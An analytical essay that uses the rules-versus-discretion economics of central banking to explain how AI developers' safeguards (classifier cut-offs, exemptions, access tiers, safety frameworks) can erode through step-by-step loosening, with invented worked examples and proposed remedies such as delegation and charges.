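# Rules and Discretion in Loosening AI Deployment Safeguards

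## How AI safeguards are loosened, and who decides

Companies that build large AI models, such as Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), use safeguards to limit what people can do with the models they release. These safeguards can be filters, access checks, usage rules or caps on use. For example, a filter may cut off a conversation about growing a pathogen, or a company may offer its most capable model only to customers whose identity it has checked.

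Safeguards exist mainly because the same knowledge can be used for good or harm. Virology helps both vaccine developers and weapon makers, and software often can't tell which one is asking. Every safeguard therefore also blocks some harmless requests, known as false positives. Users dislike these, and rivals may have fewer of them, so developers loosen their safeguards after release.

Loosening a safeguard is often the right thing to do. The concern is the combined effect of many such decisions when a company has promised a certain level of protection but lets its staff relax it case by case. Central banks have long faced a similar problem with promises about inflation.

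Loosening means a change that lets through more harmful use than before, whatever else it achieves. The term doesn't imply blame, since a developer can have good reasons to loosen. Some changes look like loosening from outside but don't meet this definition. When a model suddenly refuses less, users can't tell from that alone whether the developer gave in to pressure, corrected a badly drawn safeguard, or built a better one that blocks fewer harmless requests and misses no more of the harmful ones.

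### Where a limit can give way

The most technical place to loosen a safeguard is the cut-off score of a classifier, a separate model that scores requests or answers and blocks or reroutes those above the cut-off. Raising the cut-off stops fewer harmless requests but lets more harmful ones through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", which means deliberately setting the cut-off strictly enough to block requests that the company thinks are probably benign. A wider margin blocks more of these requests but misses fewer dangerous ones. Staff can also change what the classifier looks for. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes rewriting the rules from which the classifier learns, asking experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retraining it. These decisions are mostly the developer's own technical work, and they can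 take effect quickly. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model at launch but got a normal answer days later.

An exemption is permission for a named user or group to work without a safeguard that applies to others. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes giving some customers access without the company's weapons classifiers where their business requires it. Staff vet these customers by hand, checking that the organisation is legitimate, follows company policy and keeps its information secure. The report lists abuse of exemptions among the ways an attacker might get help, and the company pays outside firms to watch for leaked access keys from exempted organisations. Exempting a laboratory causes no extra harm if it never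 misuses the exemption or loses its keys, but nobody can be sure of that when deciding whether to grant one.

An access tier does the same for a whole class of users who meet stated conditions. Outsiders can help make this decision. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says that biology and chemistry researchers must for now use its less capable Opus models, while the company sets up a programme with the US government to give life-science professionals its stronger Mythos models. In practice, the distinction between tiers and cut-offs is not always clear. Anthropic is working "account trust signals" into the safeguards for its Opus 5 and 5.5 models, so a user's access may depend partly on who they are.

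The usage policy, the company's written terms on what customers may do, sits above these. It doesn't block anything by itself, but the company's monitoring staff use it to decide what to look for and as grounds for banning accounts. Removing a prohibition can therefore loosen protection without any change to the software.

The top level is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which model capabilities call for which protections. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with such a policy, and all twelve policies provided for their own revision. Senior people decide on these revisions. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with a separate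 oversight trust. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board may reverse the decision. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting this framework.

More people sign off on a change to a framework than on a change to a classifier's cut-off, and outsiders can at least read the new framework. But the cut-off determines what a user gets. If a framework requires only "robust" classifiers, a developer can weaken the protection without changing the framework's text.

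### How users press for change

The usual way to get a safeguard loosened is to complain. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* asks users to report wrongly blocked requests and says the reports help narrow the safeguards. Some users go public instead. In SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, complained that Fable 5 refused even to read a blog post.

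Customers can also leave for a rival. This is harder for outsiders to see, since people seldom announce why they cancelled, but developers do consider their rivals' actions. OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerously capable model without comparable ones. The company must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

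Pressure can change safeguards without loosening them. In June 2026, critics attacked Anthropic for hidden restrictions in Fable 5 on work related to building AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that the company apologised, made the restrictions visible and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined them.

Still, a developer that relies on user feedback will hear a lot about harmless requests that were blocked and very little about harmful ones that got through. People know immediately when a harmless request is refused, and they can complain. Someone who gets a harmful request past the filter keeps quiet, and a later victim is unlikely to learn which model was used. The developer therefore has to look for these misses itself.

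### Rules, discretion and the mixtures in between

A rule is a statement, fixed in advance, of what someone will do in particular circumstances. Discretion is the power to choose whichever action looks best when the case arises, without being bound by an earlier statement.

Magic, a company that develops coding models, came about as close to a pure rule as any developer. METR quotes its promise that once its models score above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, it will introduce a full set of dangerous-capability tests before much further development or any public release. Anyone who knows the score can tell whether the promise applies, though the benchmark may not be a good measure of danger. Microsoft instead chose qualitative thresholds, arguing that they leave flexibility while the science of risk assessment is young.

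Most policies mix rules and discretion. OpenAI has a rule that fixes in advance which test scores are signs that a model may have reached a dangerous level. The Safety Advisory Group then uses its discretion to decide whether the model has in fact crossed the fixed threshold, making a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the tests were.

Even numerical thresholds can depend on judgment. One threshold in Anthropic's policy is met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the usual rate, and it is plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling. The policy quantifies the doubling (if the usual yearly gain were ninefold, double the rate would mean roughly 81-fold), but it does not quantify "expects" or "plausible". In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) applied a related threshold from the policy's previous version and concluded that its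 model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic did not rely on those assessments alone. It had already promised a report on sabotage risks for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6, and that trigger is somewhat easier to check.

Even when a standard's wording stays the same, the company applying it has some discretion over what it requires. Anthropic's framework at one time required protection "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model. In its 2025 safeguards report, written to show that it had met this standard, Anthropic acknowledged that the phrase had several reasonable readings. It chose one that called for significant obstacles on the most likely paths to a weapon, and rejected stricter readings partly because their costs would be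 out of proportion to their benefits. That choice may well be sensible, but Anthropic made it while also being the party that had to comply.

It matters a lot whether discretion can be used to loosen safeguards or only to tighten them. An older version of Anthropic's policy, which METR quotes, required a full assessment whenever a model passed a set jump in capability or had gone through six months of accumulated improvements. The responsible officer could also order an assessment at other times, but this clause gave the officer no power to waive one, so it couldn't be used to loosen safeguards. OpenAI's clause about rivals does allow loosening, under certain conditions.

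### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A model handles 10 million sessions a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. The developer can run its classifier at a strict cut-off A or a more lenient cut-off B, or it can train a better classifier.

| Setting | Harmful sessions caught | Harmful sessions missed | Harmless sessions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off A | 950 (95%) | 50 | about 500,000 (5%) |
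| Cut-off B | 850 (85%) | 150 | about 75,000 (0.75%) |
| Better classifier | 950 (95%) | 50 | about 75,000 (0.75%) |

At cut-off A, only about one in 530 blocked sessions is harmful, so nearly everyone who complains has a fair complaint. This happens even when the classifier works as its designers intended. Harmful sessions are so rare that even a small error rate on harmless ones produces far more mistaken blocks than correct ones.

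Moving from A to B loosens the safeguard because it triples the missed harm. It also spares 425,000 harmless sessions a day, or 4,250 for each extra harmful session that gets through. That trade-off seems worthwhile if the harm is a clumsy phishing email, but probably not if it is help with a pathogen. The move is a loosening in both cases. Moving from A to the better classifier doesn't loosen the safeguard, because it spares just as many harmless sessions without missing more harm.

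Users can't tell these two moves apart, since both cut false positives by 85%. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that its retrained biology classifier sent roughly 85% fewer requests to a weaker model. The company said it had verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. It didn't say how many such requests the classifier misses, so outsiders can't tell which row of the table the change belongs in.

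There is better evidence for an earlier change. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the refusal rate for harmless queries fell by 87%, to 0.05%, while testers who made 198,000 attempts to break the system found one high-risk vulnerability. Anthropic also says the new system is more robust than the old one. The classifier therefore seems to have been improved rather than loosened, although results against testers don't measure the share of harmful sessions it catches in daily traffic.

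### Erosion

Erosion is a series of steps that loosen safeguards, in which the people in charge accept each step but would have refused all of them together at the start.

Cut-off A misses 50 harmful sessions a day. If each loosening step raises that number by 10%, the first step adds five missed sessions out of 10 million, which seems negligible. But the increases compound. After ten steps, missed harm has grown by a factor of about 2.6 (1.1^10), to roughly 130 sessions a day, and after twelve it exceeds the 150 of cut-off B. A committee that would have rejected B outright can therefore reach it through twelve approvals, none of which looked large.

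The sum is valid only if every step loosens the safeguards. But a developer may retrain a classifier between two loosenings and recover the lost protection, so the number of loosening steps is weak evidence of the overall change without a measurement at the end.

Reviewers' conclusions depend heavily on what they compare each step with. The tenth step is only a 10% increase over the previous setting, but it brings the total increase over the original setting to about 160%. Anthropic's current policy contains both kinds of comparison. The company's periodic risk reports must discuss noteworthy changes in protection since the previous report, and a small enough step might never count as noteworthy. The policy also commits the company to classifiers at least as robust as its first generation, which is a fixed reference point.

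### Telling the cases apart

Three questions sort most changes:

1. Did protection fall?
2. Did the developer give new evidence for the change?
3. Would the people in charge have approved the whole change at once?

If protection did not fall, the developer has improved the safeguard and the other questions don't arise. Finding out whether it fell requires measuring missed harm before and after the change, on the same test, because a count of false positives doesn't show how much harm the safeguard misses.

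If loosening a safeguard did reduce protection, new evidence distinguishes a correction from a concession to pressure. That evidence might be a study showing that the blocked material helps attackers less than the developer had feared, or an audit showing that a category of blocked requests contained almost no harmful ones. More complaints are weaker evidence than they seem. Anthropic said it knew when it launched Fable 5 that broad biology blocking would frustrate legitimate users, so the frustration that followed was weak evidence about whether the tradeoff was right. A report that the model won't answer "What is protein?" is more useful because it identifies a specific error that can be fixed with almost no loss of protection.

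The last question is meant to detect erosion, and it is the hardest to answer because it concerns what people would have done. The best available substitute is to compare the first setting with the latest one, review the developer's reasons for the first, and ask whether anyone would approve that change today. This is possible only if the developer kept a record of where it started.

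## Economic models in which discretion loosens too much

Economic models offer one explanation of how safeguards can erode even when nobody is careless or gives in. In these models, a competent, well-informed and well-meaning decision-maker takes the best available action every time and still ends up with a result it would have rejected in advance.

### The flood plain

The argument begins with *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), which uses houses on a flood plain as one example. Society would be better off if nobody built there. Once houses exist, though, it makes sense to protect them with dams and levees, even though these are expensive. People would live elsewhere if they knew the government would never build dams. But they can work out that it will protect a settlement once it exists, so they settle there, and the army's engineers then build the dams.

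In an invented example, living on the plain is worth 3 to the settlers, dams cost taxpayers 5, and a flood without dams would do 10 of damage. Once the houses are there, it is right to spend 5 on dams to prevent 10 of damage. But society ends up 2 worse off than if the plain had stayed empty, because taxpayers spent 5 to protect a benefit worth 3. If the settlers had known that dams would never be built, they would not have risked losing 10 to gain 3, and the plain would have stayed empty.

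The government loses because people foresaw its decision to build, even though the decision itself was not an error. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan at the outset (no dams, whatever happens) is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out.

The general argument has five premises:

1. Society has a fixed objective that everyone agrees on, and the policymaker pursues it.
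2. The policymaker knows what its actions will do, and when.
3. What people do now depends partly on what they expect the policymaker to do later.
4. People have some idea of how the policymaker's choices respond to circumstances, though they needn't forecast them perfectly.
5. At each date the policymaker picks whatever is best from then on, taking everything already done as given.

Kydland and Prescott (1977) conclude that a policymaker with discretion will usually do worse than one who follows a well-chosen rule, even if the policymaker knows the effects of each policy and society agrees on its goals. Both assumptions favor discretion. Milton Friedman had argued for rules in 1948 on the ground that policymakers know too little about the size and timing of their policies' effects. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, remarks that complaints about government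 are easy to understand under a greedy despot or where citizens' goals conflict. The 1977 result is surprising because policy goes wrong even when every household has the same tastes.

In a two-period model, second-period policy affects welfare directly, and also indirectly, because people's expectations of it influence what they do in the first period. A policymaker who waits until the second period to choose considers only the direct effect, since first-period behavior can no longer change, while one who plans at the start considers both. The two choices coincide only if people don't react to expected policy or if their reactions don't affect welfare.

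Patents have the same structure. Once someone has invented a product, letting everybody copy it is efficient. But few people would recommend deciding whether to allow copying after each invention is finished, because inventors would expect it to be allowed and would invent less. The usual debate is about the rule, specifically how long a patent should last.

Kydland and Prescott also simulated a government that keeps re-optimising while ignoring how people adapt to its policies. Officials set a tax credit for business investment, assuming that firms will keep to their old pattern of investing. Firms adjust to the new credit, economists re-estimate the pattern, and officials set the credit again. In one run, the first two rounds improved performance, but it fell after the third and settled at a level clearly worse than if the credit had been left alone. In another, the swings grew with every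 round. These simulations show that such a path is possible, but they don't measure how common it is in real economies. Still, a developer that retunes a classifier on last month's traffic is in a similar position, because that traffic came from users responding to the cut-off then in place.

### Why surprises pay

*A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1981) works out the argument for inflation, Kydland and Prescott's main example. In both models, unemployment falls when prices rise faster than people expected. A government welcomes this because taxes and unemployment benefits already hold employment below the level that would be best for everyone. Surprise inflation also reduces the real value of government debt. A follow-up, *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983), estimates this reduction at about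 $10 billion for each extra percentage point of surprise inflation, given the US debt of 1981.

But people know this about their government, so they come to expect the extra inflation and it no longer surprises them. Unemployment ends up where it would have been anyway, and inflation is higher.

### The same model with safeguards

Carrying the model over to AI safeguards takes only a change of labels, though the labels may not fit. Let x be how much looser a safeguard is than safety justifies, and let e be the looseness that users expect. In each period the developer's loss is

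x² − 4(x − e)

The first term is harm, which grows faster as x rises. The second is goodwill, which the developer earns only from concessions users did not expect. If users expected more than they got, goodwill turns into resentment. This is Barro and Gordon's 1983 cost function with illustrative numbers.

Under discretion, the developer chooses x after e has formed. A small increase in x changes the loss by 2x − 4 per unit, so the loss is lowest at x = 2, whatever e is. Users who understand the developer's position therefore expect 2. The concession surprises nobody, and the loss is 2² − 4(2 − 2) = 4.

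Now suppose the developer can promise x = 0 and is certain to keep the promise. Users expect 0 and get 0, and the developer's loss is 0. It would do even better if users believed the promise and the developer then chose x = 2. Its loss would be 4 − 8 = −4, which is a gain.

| Developer's loss | It stays strict (x = 0) | It loosens (x = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Users expect strictness (e = 0) | 0 | −4 |
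| Users expect leniency (e = 2) | 8 | 4 |

In both rows, loosening leaves the developer 4 better off than staying strict. Users who can work this out won't believe an unenforced promise to stay strict. Holding firm is especially unpleasant for a developer whose users already expect leniency, because its loss is then 8, twice what it would be if it loosened (bottom row).

The outcome depends heavily on the reward for a surprise. If that reward doubles from 4 to 8, perhaps because a rival has just launched and customers are choosing between the two products, discretion gives x = 4 and a loss of 16. The extra looseness brings no benefit because users expect it.

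### How far reputation can hold a promise

A developer deals with many of the same users repeatedly, which gives it a reason to keep its word. Barro and Gordon assume that after a broken promise, people expect the discretionary level for one period and then trust the policymaker again. Let d be the weight the developer puts on the next period relative to this one, and let r be the looseness it has promised.

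Keeping the promise costs r² in this period. Breaking it by choosing 2 costs 4 − 4(2 − r). The gain from breaking it is the difference, which simplifies to (2 − r)². In the next period the developer then pays 4 instead of r², and from today's point of view that costs it d(4 − r²). The promise holds only if the gain is no larger than this later cost:

(2 − r)² ≤ d(4 − r²)

Since 4 − r² equals (2 − r)(2 + r), both sides can be divided by (2 − r). That leaves 2 − r ≤ d(2 + r), so the tightest promise that holds is

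r = 2(1 − d)/(1 + d)

The best believable promise is 0.11 for a patient developer with d = 0.9, which is close to the ideal, and 0.67 for one that gives the next period half the weight of this one. A promise of exactly zero never holds, because breaking it gains 4 now and loses only 4d later. Barro and Gordon say that this last result depends on the cost function, and that the ideal rule might be enforceable with a different one. It is more generally true that the less weight a developer gives the future, the looser its best believable promise.

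A developer can therefore promise too much. With d = 0.5, users will believe a promise of 0.67 and the developer will keep it, for a loss of about 0.44 a period. If it promises 0 instead, users will see that it has reason to break its word and will expect 2. The stricter promise then produces looser safeguards and a loss of 4.

Reputation works better when distrust lasts longer. If distrust lasts two periods, the later loss from a broken promise rises to (d + d²)(4 − r²), and at d = 0.9 even a promise of zero holds. Below d = 0.5, though, not even permanent distrust can sustain a promise of zero. If users forgive at once, reputation doesn't enforce any promise. Barro and Gordon admit they have no satisfactory way to say how long distrust will last, so their model can show what the strength of reputation depends on but can't predict how well it works in a given case.

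Fear of being overtaken makes it harder for a firm to keep a tight promise. Barro and Gordon treat a chance that the game will end as a lower weight on the future. Suppose the patient developer, with d = 0.9, comes to believe that a rival has a one-in-three chance each period of making it irrelevant. Its d falls to 0.6, and the tightest promise it can keep loosens from 0.11 to 0.5, even though its view of the harm hasn't changed. A developer convinced that the current product cycle will decide everything has a d close to zero, and can credibly promise hardly anything tighter than 2. So reputation is weakest during a close race, which is also when surprise concessions are likely to win the most customers.

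A known final date is worse still. No punishment can follow the last period, so the promise fails then. That removes the reason to keep it in the period before, and so on back to the start. Announcing when a model will be retired should not create this problem if users' expectations carry over to the company's next model, as they presumably do.

### Do users behave as the model assumes?

The model doesn't require users to have much foresight, because Kydland and Prescott's argument needs only partial predictability. AI users have some basis for prediction, since Anthropic tells them that reports of wrongly blocked requests help it narrow its safeguards. A company buying access for hundreds of staff will probably think about how the limits will change, though a casual user probably won't.

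A bigger difficulty is that people can see inflation in the shops, but users see only refusals and not x, the harmful use that gets through. A developer that trains a better classifier can please its users with fewer refusals while x stays at zero. Central banks in the model have no equivalent option. For developers, it reduces the temptation to loosen too much for as long as engineers keep finding improvements, but it also makes cheating harder to detect. Barro and Gordon discuss a related case, in which people can't tell how much of the inflation the policymaker intended. People might then withdraw their trust whenever inflation passes a critical level, so they would sometimes punish a policymaker who did nothing wrong.

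The punishment can occur even if users are delighted by an unexpected concession, because they need only take it for granted afterwards. The developer is then in the bottom row of the table, where it must keep safeguards loose to avoid resentment and gets no credit for doing so.

The shakiest premise is that expected leniency is worth nothing to the firm. The theory behind the model explains why only surprises count for jobs, but no comparable theory exists for software customers. A toxicologist keeps paying for a model that she knows will answer toxicology questions. Suppose that only a quarter of the value of leniency depends on surprise, so that the loss becomes x² − 3x − (x − e). Discretion still gives x = 2, but a developer that could bind itself would now choose 1.5, because customers pay for leniency even when they expect it. Binding the decision now removes only a quarter of the excess,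 whereas in the original model it removed all of it.

So an outsider who finds a safeguard looser than safety justifies can't infer that discretion is to blame, because the firm may have been willing to write some of that looseness into a rule. This is likely when the harm falls on people outside the firm. Barro and Gordon's policymaker shares the public's preferences, while a company may bear only part of the damage its model causes. If it bears half, the harm term in its loss shrinks to x²/2, discretion gives x = 4, and the real harm is 16 instead of 4.

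### From a jump to a slide

In the model so far, users foresee everything, so looseness goes straight to 2 and stays there instead of rising gradually. Two changes make the rise gradual. First, users learn slowly, expecting in each period whatever they got in the last. Second, each addition to a surprise is worth less than the one before, as in Barro and Gordon's 1981 model. Suppose the developer wants to exceed expected looseness by 2 and suffers when it falls short, so that its loss is x² + (2 − (x − e))². Its best choice is then halfway between 2 and whatever users expect.

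| Period | Users expect | Loss if the developer stays there | Looseness it chooses | Loss after choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 6.25 | 1.75 | 6.13 |
| Eventually | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |

Each step is better for the developer than staying put, and each is smaller than the one before. Yet this erosion raises the loss to 8, when it would have stayed at 4 if the developer had never moved. This version adds assumptions to Barro and Gordon's model, the most important being that users learn slowly. Users who looked further ahead would expect 2 from the beginning.

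### Two rival explanations

Safeguards could also loosen because past concessions attract new demands. In *Economics of Shortage* (1980), János Kornai described state-owned firms in socialist economies that ran losses year after year because their managers expected the state to cover them. He called this a soft budget constraint. Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin later modelled it as a problem between a lender and its borrowers in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (1995). Suppose a bad project costs 10, then turns out to need another 10, and pays back 15. A lender who knew this at the start would refuse to fund it, because it loses 5 overall. But once the first 10 is spent, spending another 10 to get 15 makes sense. Borrowers know that the lender will reason this way, so they propose bad projects.

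For safeguards, the borrower would be a customer who builds a product on answers at or just beyond the developer's limits, then asks for an exemption. Refusing would destroy the customer's work, so the developer agrees, and other customers learn that building first and asking later works. The problem is the same as in the flood plain example, with customers in place of settlers. It is also a form of time inconsistency, but it depends on customers making investments they can't easily undo, not on the doubtful premise about surprises. It therefore seems to fit exemptions and access tiers better than it fits a classifier's cut-off, which affects millions of people who have invested nothing.

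A race between firms can loosen safeguards too much even if no firm's preferences change. Suppose two developers each lose nothing if both stay strict. If only one loosens, it gains 2 and the strict one loses 5 as customers leave. If both loosen, each loses 3. Each developer does better by loosening whatever the other does, so both loosen and end up worse off than if they had stayed strict. They could have foreseen this from the start. Anthropic has made a collective-action argument of this kind about its own safety framework, and OpenAI's clause about rivals addresses the same concern.

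The two models call for different remedies. In Barro and Gordon's model, a developer that binds itself gains even if its rivals don't bind themselves, since its loss falls from 4 to 0. In the race, a developer that binds itself alone sees its loss rise from 3 to 5. A developer in a race should therefore want an agreement or a law that also covers its rivals, and may be right to avoid a promise that covers only itself.

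It is hard to tell from a developer's behaviour which explanation applies. Loosening safeguards straight after a rival's launch looks like a race, but the launch also raises the reward for surprising users and lowers the weight the developer puts on the future, so the model based on those incentives predicts the same behaviour. A rise in requests for exemptions after the developer has granted some would point towards the soft budget constraint. These pressures can also operate together, in which case a developer that removed one would still face the others.

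### Can a developer simply decline?

Some economists think the trap is largely imaginary, because a decision-maker that sees that exploiting people's expectations achieves nothing can stop doing it. Bennett McCallum, a monetary economist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) that there is no reason to presume that a central bank that cannot bind itself will produce too much inflation. It can respond to recessions and booms as flexibly as it likes while keeping average inflation at the right level.

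Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the US Federal Reserve, reported in *Central Banking in Theory and Practice* (1998) that he had never seen the supposed temptation at work at the Fed. He thought a central bank avoids the problem by not trying to push unemployment below its normal level. This would work in Barro and Gordon's 1981 model, where excess inflation is proportional to the gap between normal unemployment and the lower level the policymaker would like.

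The standard reply is that a promise of such restraint isn't credible, because everyone knows that giving in will look best when the time comes. McCallum (2004), in *The 2004 Nobel Prize in Economics*, answered that this reply assumes people understand a new policy from its first day. In practice, McCallum argued, they learn by watching, so a policymaker who behaves consistently will eventually convince them.

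Suppose that in the safeguard model users expect a looseness of 2, the developer holds at 0 regardless, and users move halfway towards what they see in each period. The developer's losses are 8, 4, 2, 1 and so on, whereas giving in would mean a loss of 4 every period. After four periods, holding firm has led to a total loss of 15, compared with 16 for giving in, and its total stays lower from then on. If the developer discounts the future, holding firm is better whenever d is above two thirds. McCallum's advice therefore suits a patient developer. The developer that feared being overtaken, whose d was 0.6, would still give in.

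A developer that has won its users' trust can still gain 4 by betraying it, and Kydland and Prescott find it hard to blame a policymaker who takes the best action available. In remarks published by the Kansas City Fed, McCallum described rule-like behaviour as responding systematically to conditions while declining to exploit the expectations that people already hold. This approach is meant to exclude that kind of opportunism without tying anyone to a formula. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* uses the example of a flood plain to explain that a rule can be unconditional ("no flood relief, period") or can set different responses for different circumstances in advance.

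A rule can also be revised. McCallum (2003), in *Misconceptions Regarding Rules vs. Discretion for Monetary Policy*, allows this when the policymaker's understanding or preferences change, provided that the revision follows a systematic process and the new rule gives no special weight to conditions at the time of the change. A developer could apply this by asking whether it would want a proposed cut-off as its standing policy if it didn't know which rival was about to launch or how strong the current complaints were. This test would allow revisions based on new evidence about the danger, but not on a week of anger on social media.

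A company may be less able than a central bank to hold itself to that standard. Blinder's colleagues had no customers to lose, and they voted together on a single interest rate. At a developer, the people who see the trap may work on safety while the people who move the cut-off are responsible for sales, and perhaps neither group sees the whole series of changes. The organisation as a whole has to restrain itself, which is harder than one sensible person declining to loosen a safeguard.

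McCallum also doubted that the problem could be solved by having someone higher up take the choice away from those who feel the pressure. In the 1995 paper he argued that if the lack of a binding commitment is a problem, it applies to the government and the central bank together, so a contract between them only relocates the temptation. Similarly, a company's board that forbids its staff to loosen a safeguard can still change its own mind, and the same customers and rivals will give it reasons to.

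## Economic models of when and how a rule should bend

The right level of looseness, assumed to be zero so far, changes in practice as people learn how much each topic helps attackers. A study may show that a blocked topic gives them almost no help, or somebody may find that a harmless-looking topic gives them a lot. A developer committed to one fixed setting can't respond to either discovery.

Let s be the looseness that today's evidence justifies. It averages zero. It is positive when the safeguard turns out to be stricter than it needs to be, and negative when the danger turns out to be worse than anyone thought. Users form their expectation e before the evidence arrives, and the developer chooses x afterwards. Its loss becomes

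(x − s)² − 4(x − e)

The first term now counts mistakes in both directions, since a safeguard that is stricter than the evidence justifies blocks useful work for nothing.

A developer with discretion chooses x = s + 2, which follows the evidence exactly but adds the same excess of 2 as before. Users expect that excess, so the loss averages 4. The fixed rule x = 0 removes the excess but leaves the safeguard wrong by s every time, so the average loss is the variance of s. The rule is therefore better only when the variance is below 4, that is, when the standard deviation (roughly, the typical size of a swing in s) is below 2.

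A developer would lose nothing on average if it always set x = s and users trusted it to do so. But a developer free to follow s is also free to add the 2. Rogoff (2021), in *Risks to Central-Bank Independence*, calls this a fundamental tradeoff between credibility and flexibility, and thinks it appears in any realistic model.

### When uncertainty favours discretion

AI looks like a case for discretion, because its risks are poorly understood and s could vary widely. Rogoff illustrates the danger of a rigid rule with Milton Friedman's proposal to fix the growth rate of the money supply in the US constitution. Friedman didn't foresee how much payment systems would change, and those changes made the demand for money so unstable that the rule would have been a mistake.

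Uncertainty about s favours discretion only if the developer can learn enough about s before it has to choose. Suppose the variance of s is 9, and what the developer learns in time removes only a third of it. The fixed rule has an expected loss of 9. Discretion has an expected loss of 10, the usual 4 plus the remaining variance of 6, so it is worse even though s has a standard deviation of 3. If the developer could remove two thirds of the variance, discretion's expected loss would fall to 7 and it would be better than the rule.

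So a poorly understood technology calls for discretion only if the people given that discretion will learn something before the next chance to rewrite the rule. A limit that a board reviews twice a year needs less flexibility than one that must last five years.

### Writing the evidence into the rule

If everybody could observe s, the dilemma would disappear, because the developer could publish the rule x = s and anyone could check whether it was followed. Some AI safety policies attempt this. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, described "if-then commitments", which require protections Y to be in place if a model has capability X. Its main example is a model that could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. A company can sign such a commitment without believing that the capability is close, which makes agreement easier.

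Measurement is the weak point. The ideal experiment would give novices a model and basic equipment and see whether they could produce and release a weapon, but nobody will run it. Developers mostly use much easier tests, such as biology questions. A model that does badly on these is probably far from dangerous, but a good score doesn't show that it is dangerous. Scores can also mislead because a failing model may succeed with better prompting or a passing one may have memorised the answers. For these reasons, some companies leave a buffer by acting when a capability looks near.

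Even a noisy measurement can be worth following. Suppose s is spread evenly between −3 and 3, so its variance is 3, and a public test measures it with an error variance of 1. Setting x equal to the test result gives an expected loss of 1, compared with 3 under the fixed rule. Setting x to three quarters of the result lowers the loss further, to 0.75.

Much of the evidence about misuse isn't public, though. Developers see their own traffic and failed tests, and outsiders would have to take their word for what this evidence justifies. Most of the other remedies are meant to use such private knowledge without requiring trust in the person who has it.

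### Putting someone stricter in charge

In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Rogoff (1985) proposed appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation, relative to employment, than society does. For safeguards, this means giving the decision to someone who cares less about pleasing users. If that person's loss has 1 in place of 4, they choose x = s + 0.5, and the real loss falls from 4 to 0.25. Someone who didn't care at all about pleasing users would choose x = s and reach the ideal.

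This version overstates the benefit of delegation, because in Rogoff's own model the strict banker also responds too little to shocks, so employment swings more than it should. To include this effect, we can return to the loss in which each addition to a surprise is worth less than the one before, and let the surprise that users need vary by s. The loss becomes x² + (2 + s − (x − e))². For example, s might be high when an outbreak leaves researchers urgently needing answers that the safeguard blocks. If s has a standard deviation of 2, the results are as follows.

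| Who decides | Looseness chosen | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who shares society's preferences | 2 + s/2 | 10 |
| Someone who weighs harm three times as heavily | 0.67 + s/4 | 6.94 |
| Someone who cares only about harm | 0 | 8 |
| Nobody (a binding rule that follows s) | s/2 | 6 |

The stricter person cuts the excess to a third but gives researchers only half the extra help they should get in an emergency, and the zealot gives them none. Rogoff proved that the ideal appointee puts a "large, but finite" weight on inflation. In this example, a weight of about three is close to the best.

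Rogoff's paper also faced McCallum's objection that delegation merely relocates the temptation. Rogoff recalls referees complaining that an independent central bank was only a veil, which the government could remove whenever it liked. The answer was that independence creates frictions that might be enough. A company could create similar frictions by giving its head of safety the final say on loosening safeguards. The chief executive could still overrule or replace that person, but less quietly than a product manager can move a cut-off.

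### Charging for looseness

Carl Walsh, another monetary economist, modelled a change to the central banker's pay rather than preferences. Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, showed that a contract tying pay to realised inflation removes excess inflation while keeping the best response to shocks, even when the banker has private information.

Suppose the safeguard model adds a charge of 4 per unit of looseness for whoever sets x. Their loss becomes (x − s)² − 4(x − e) + 4x. The charge cancels the reward for a surprise, so they choose x = s and the average loss is zero. Nobody has to verify s, because the person who knows it no longer has a reason to misuse it.

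But the charge has to match the temptation. If the temptation is 8, a charge of 4 leaves an excess of 2 and a loss of 4. If the charge is 8 and the temptation is 4, the safeguard is too strict by 2 and the loss is again 4. *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability* adds that a simple charge on inflation is not the best contract when the central bank doesn't share society's preferences.

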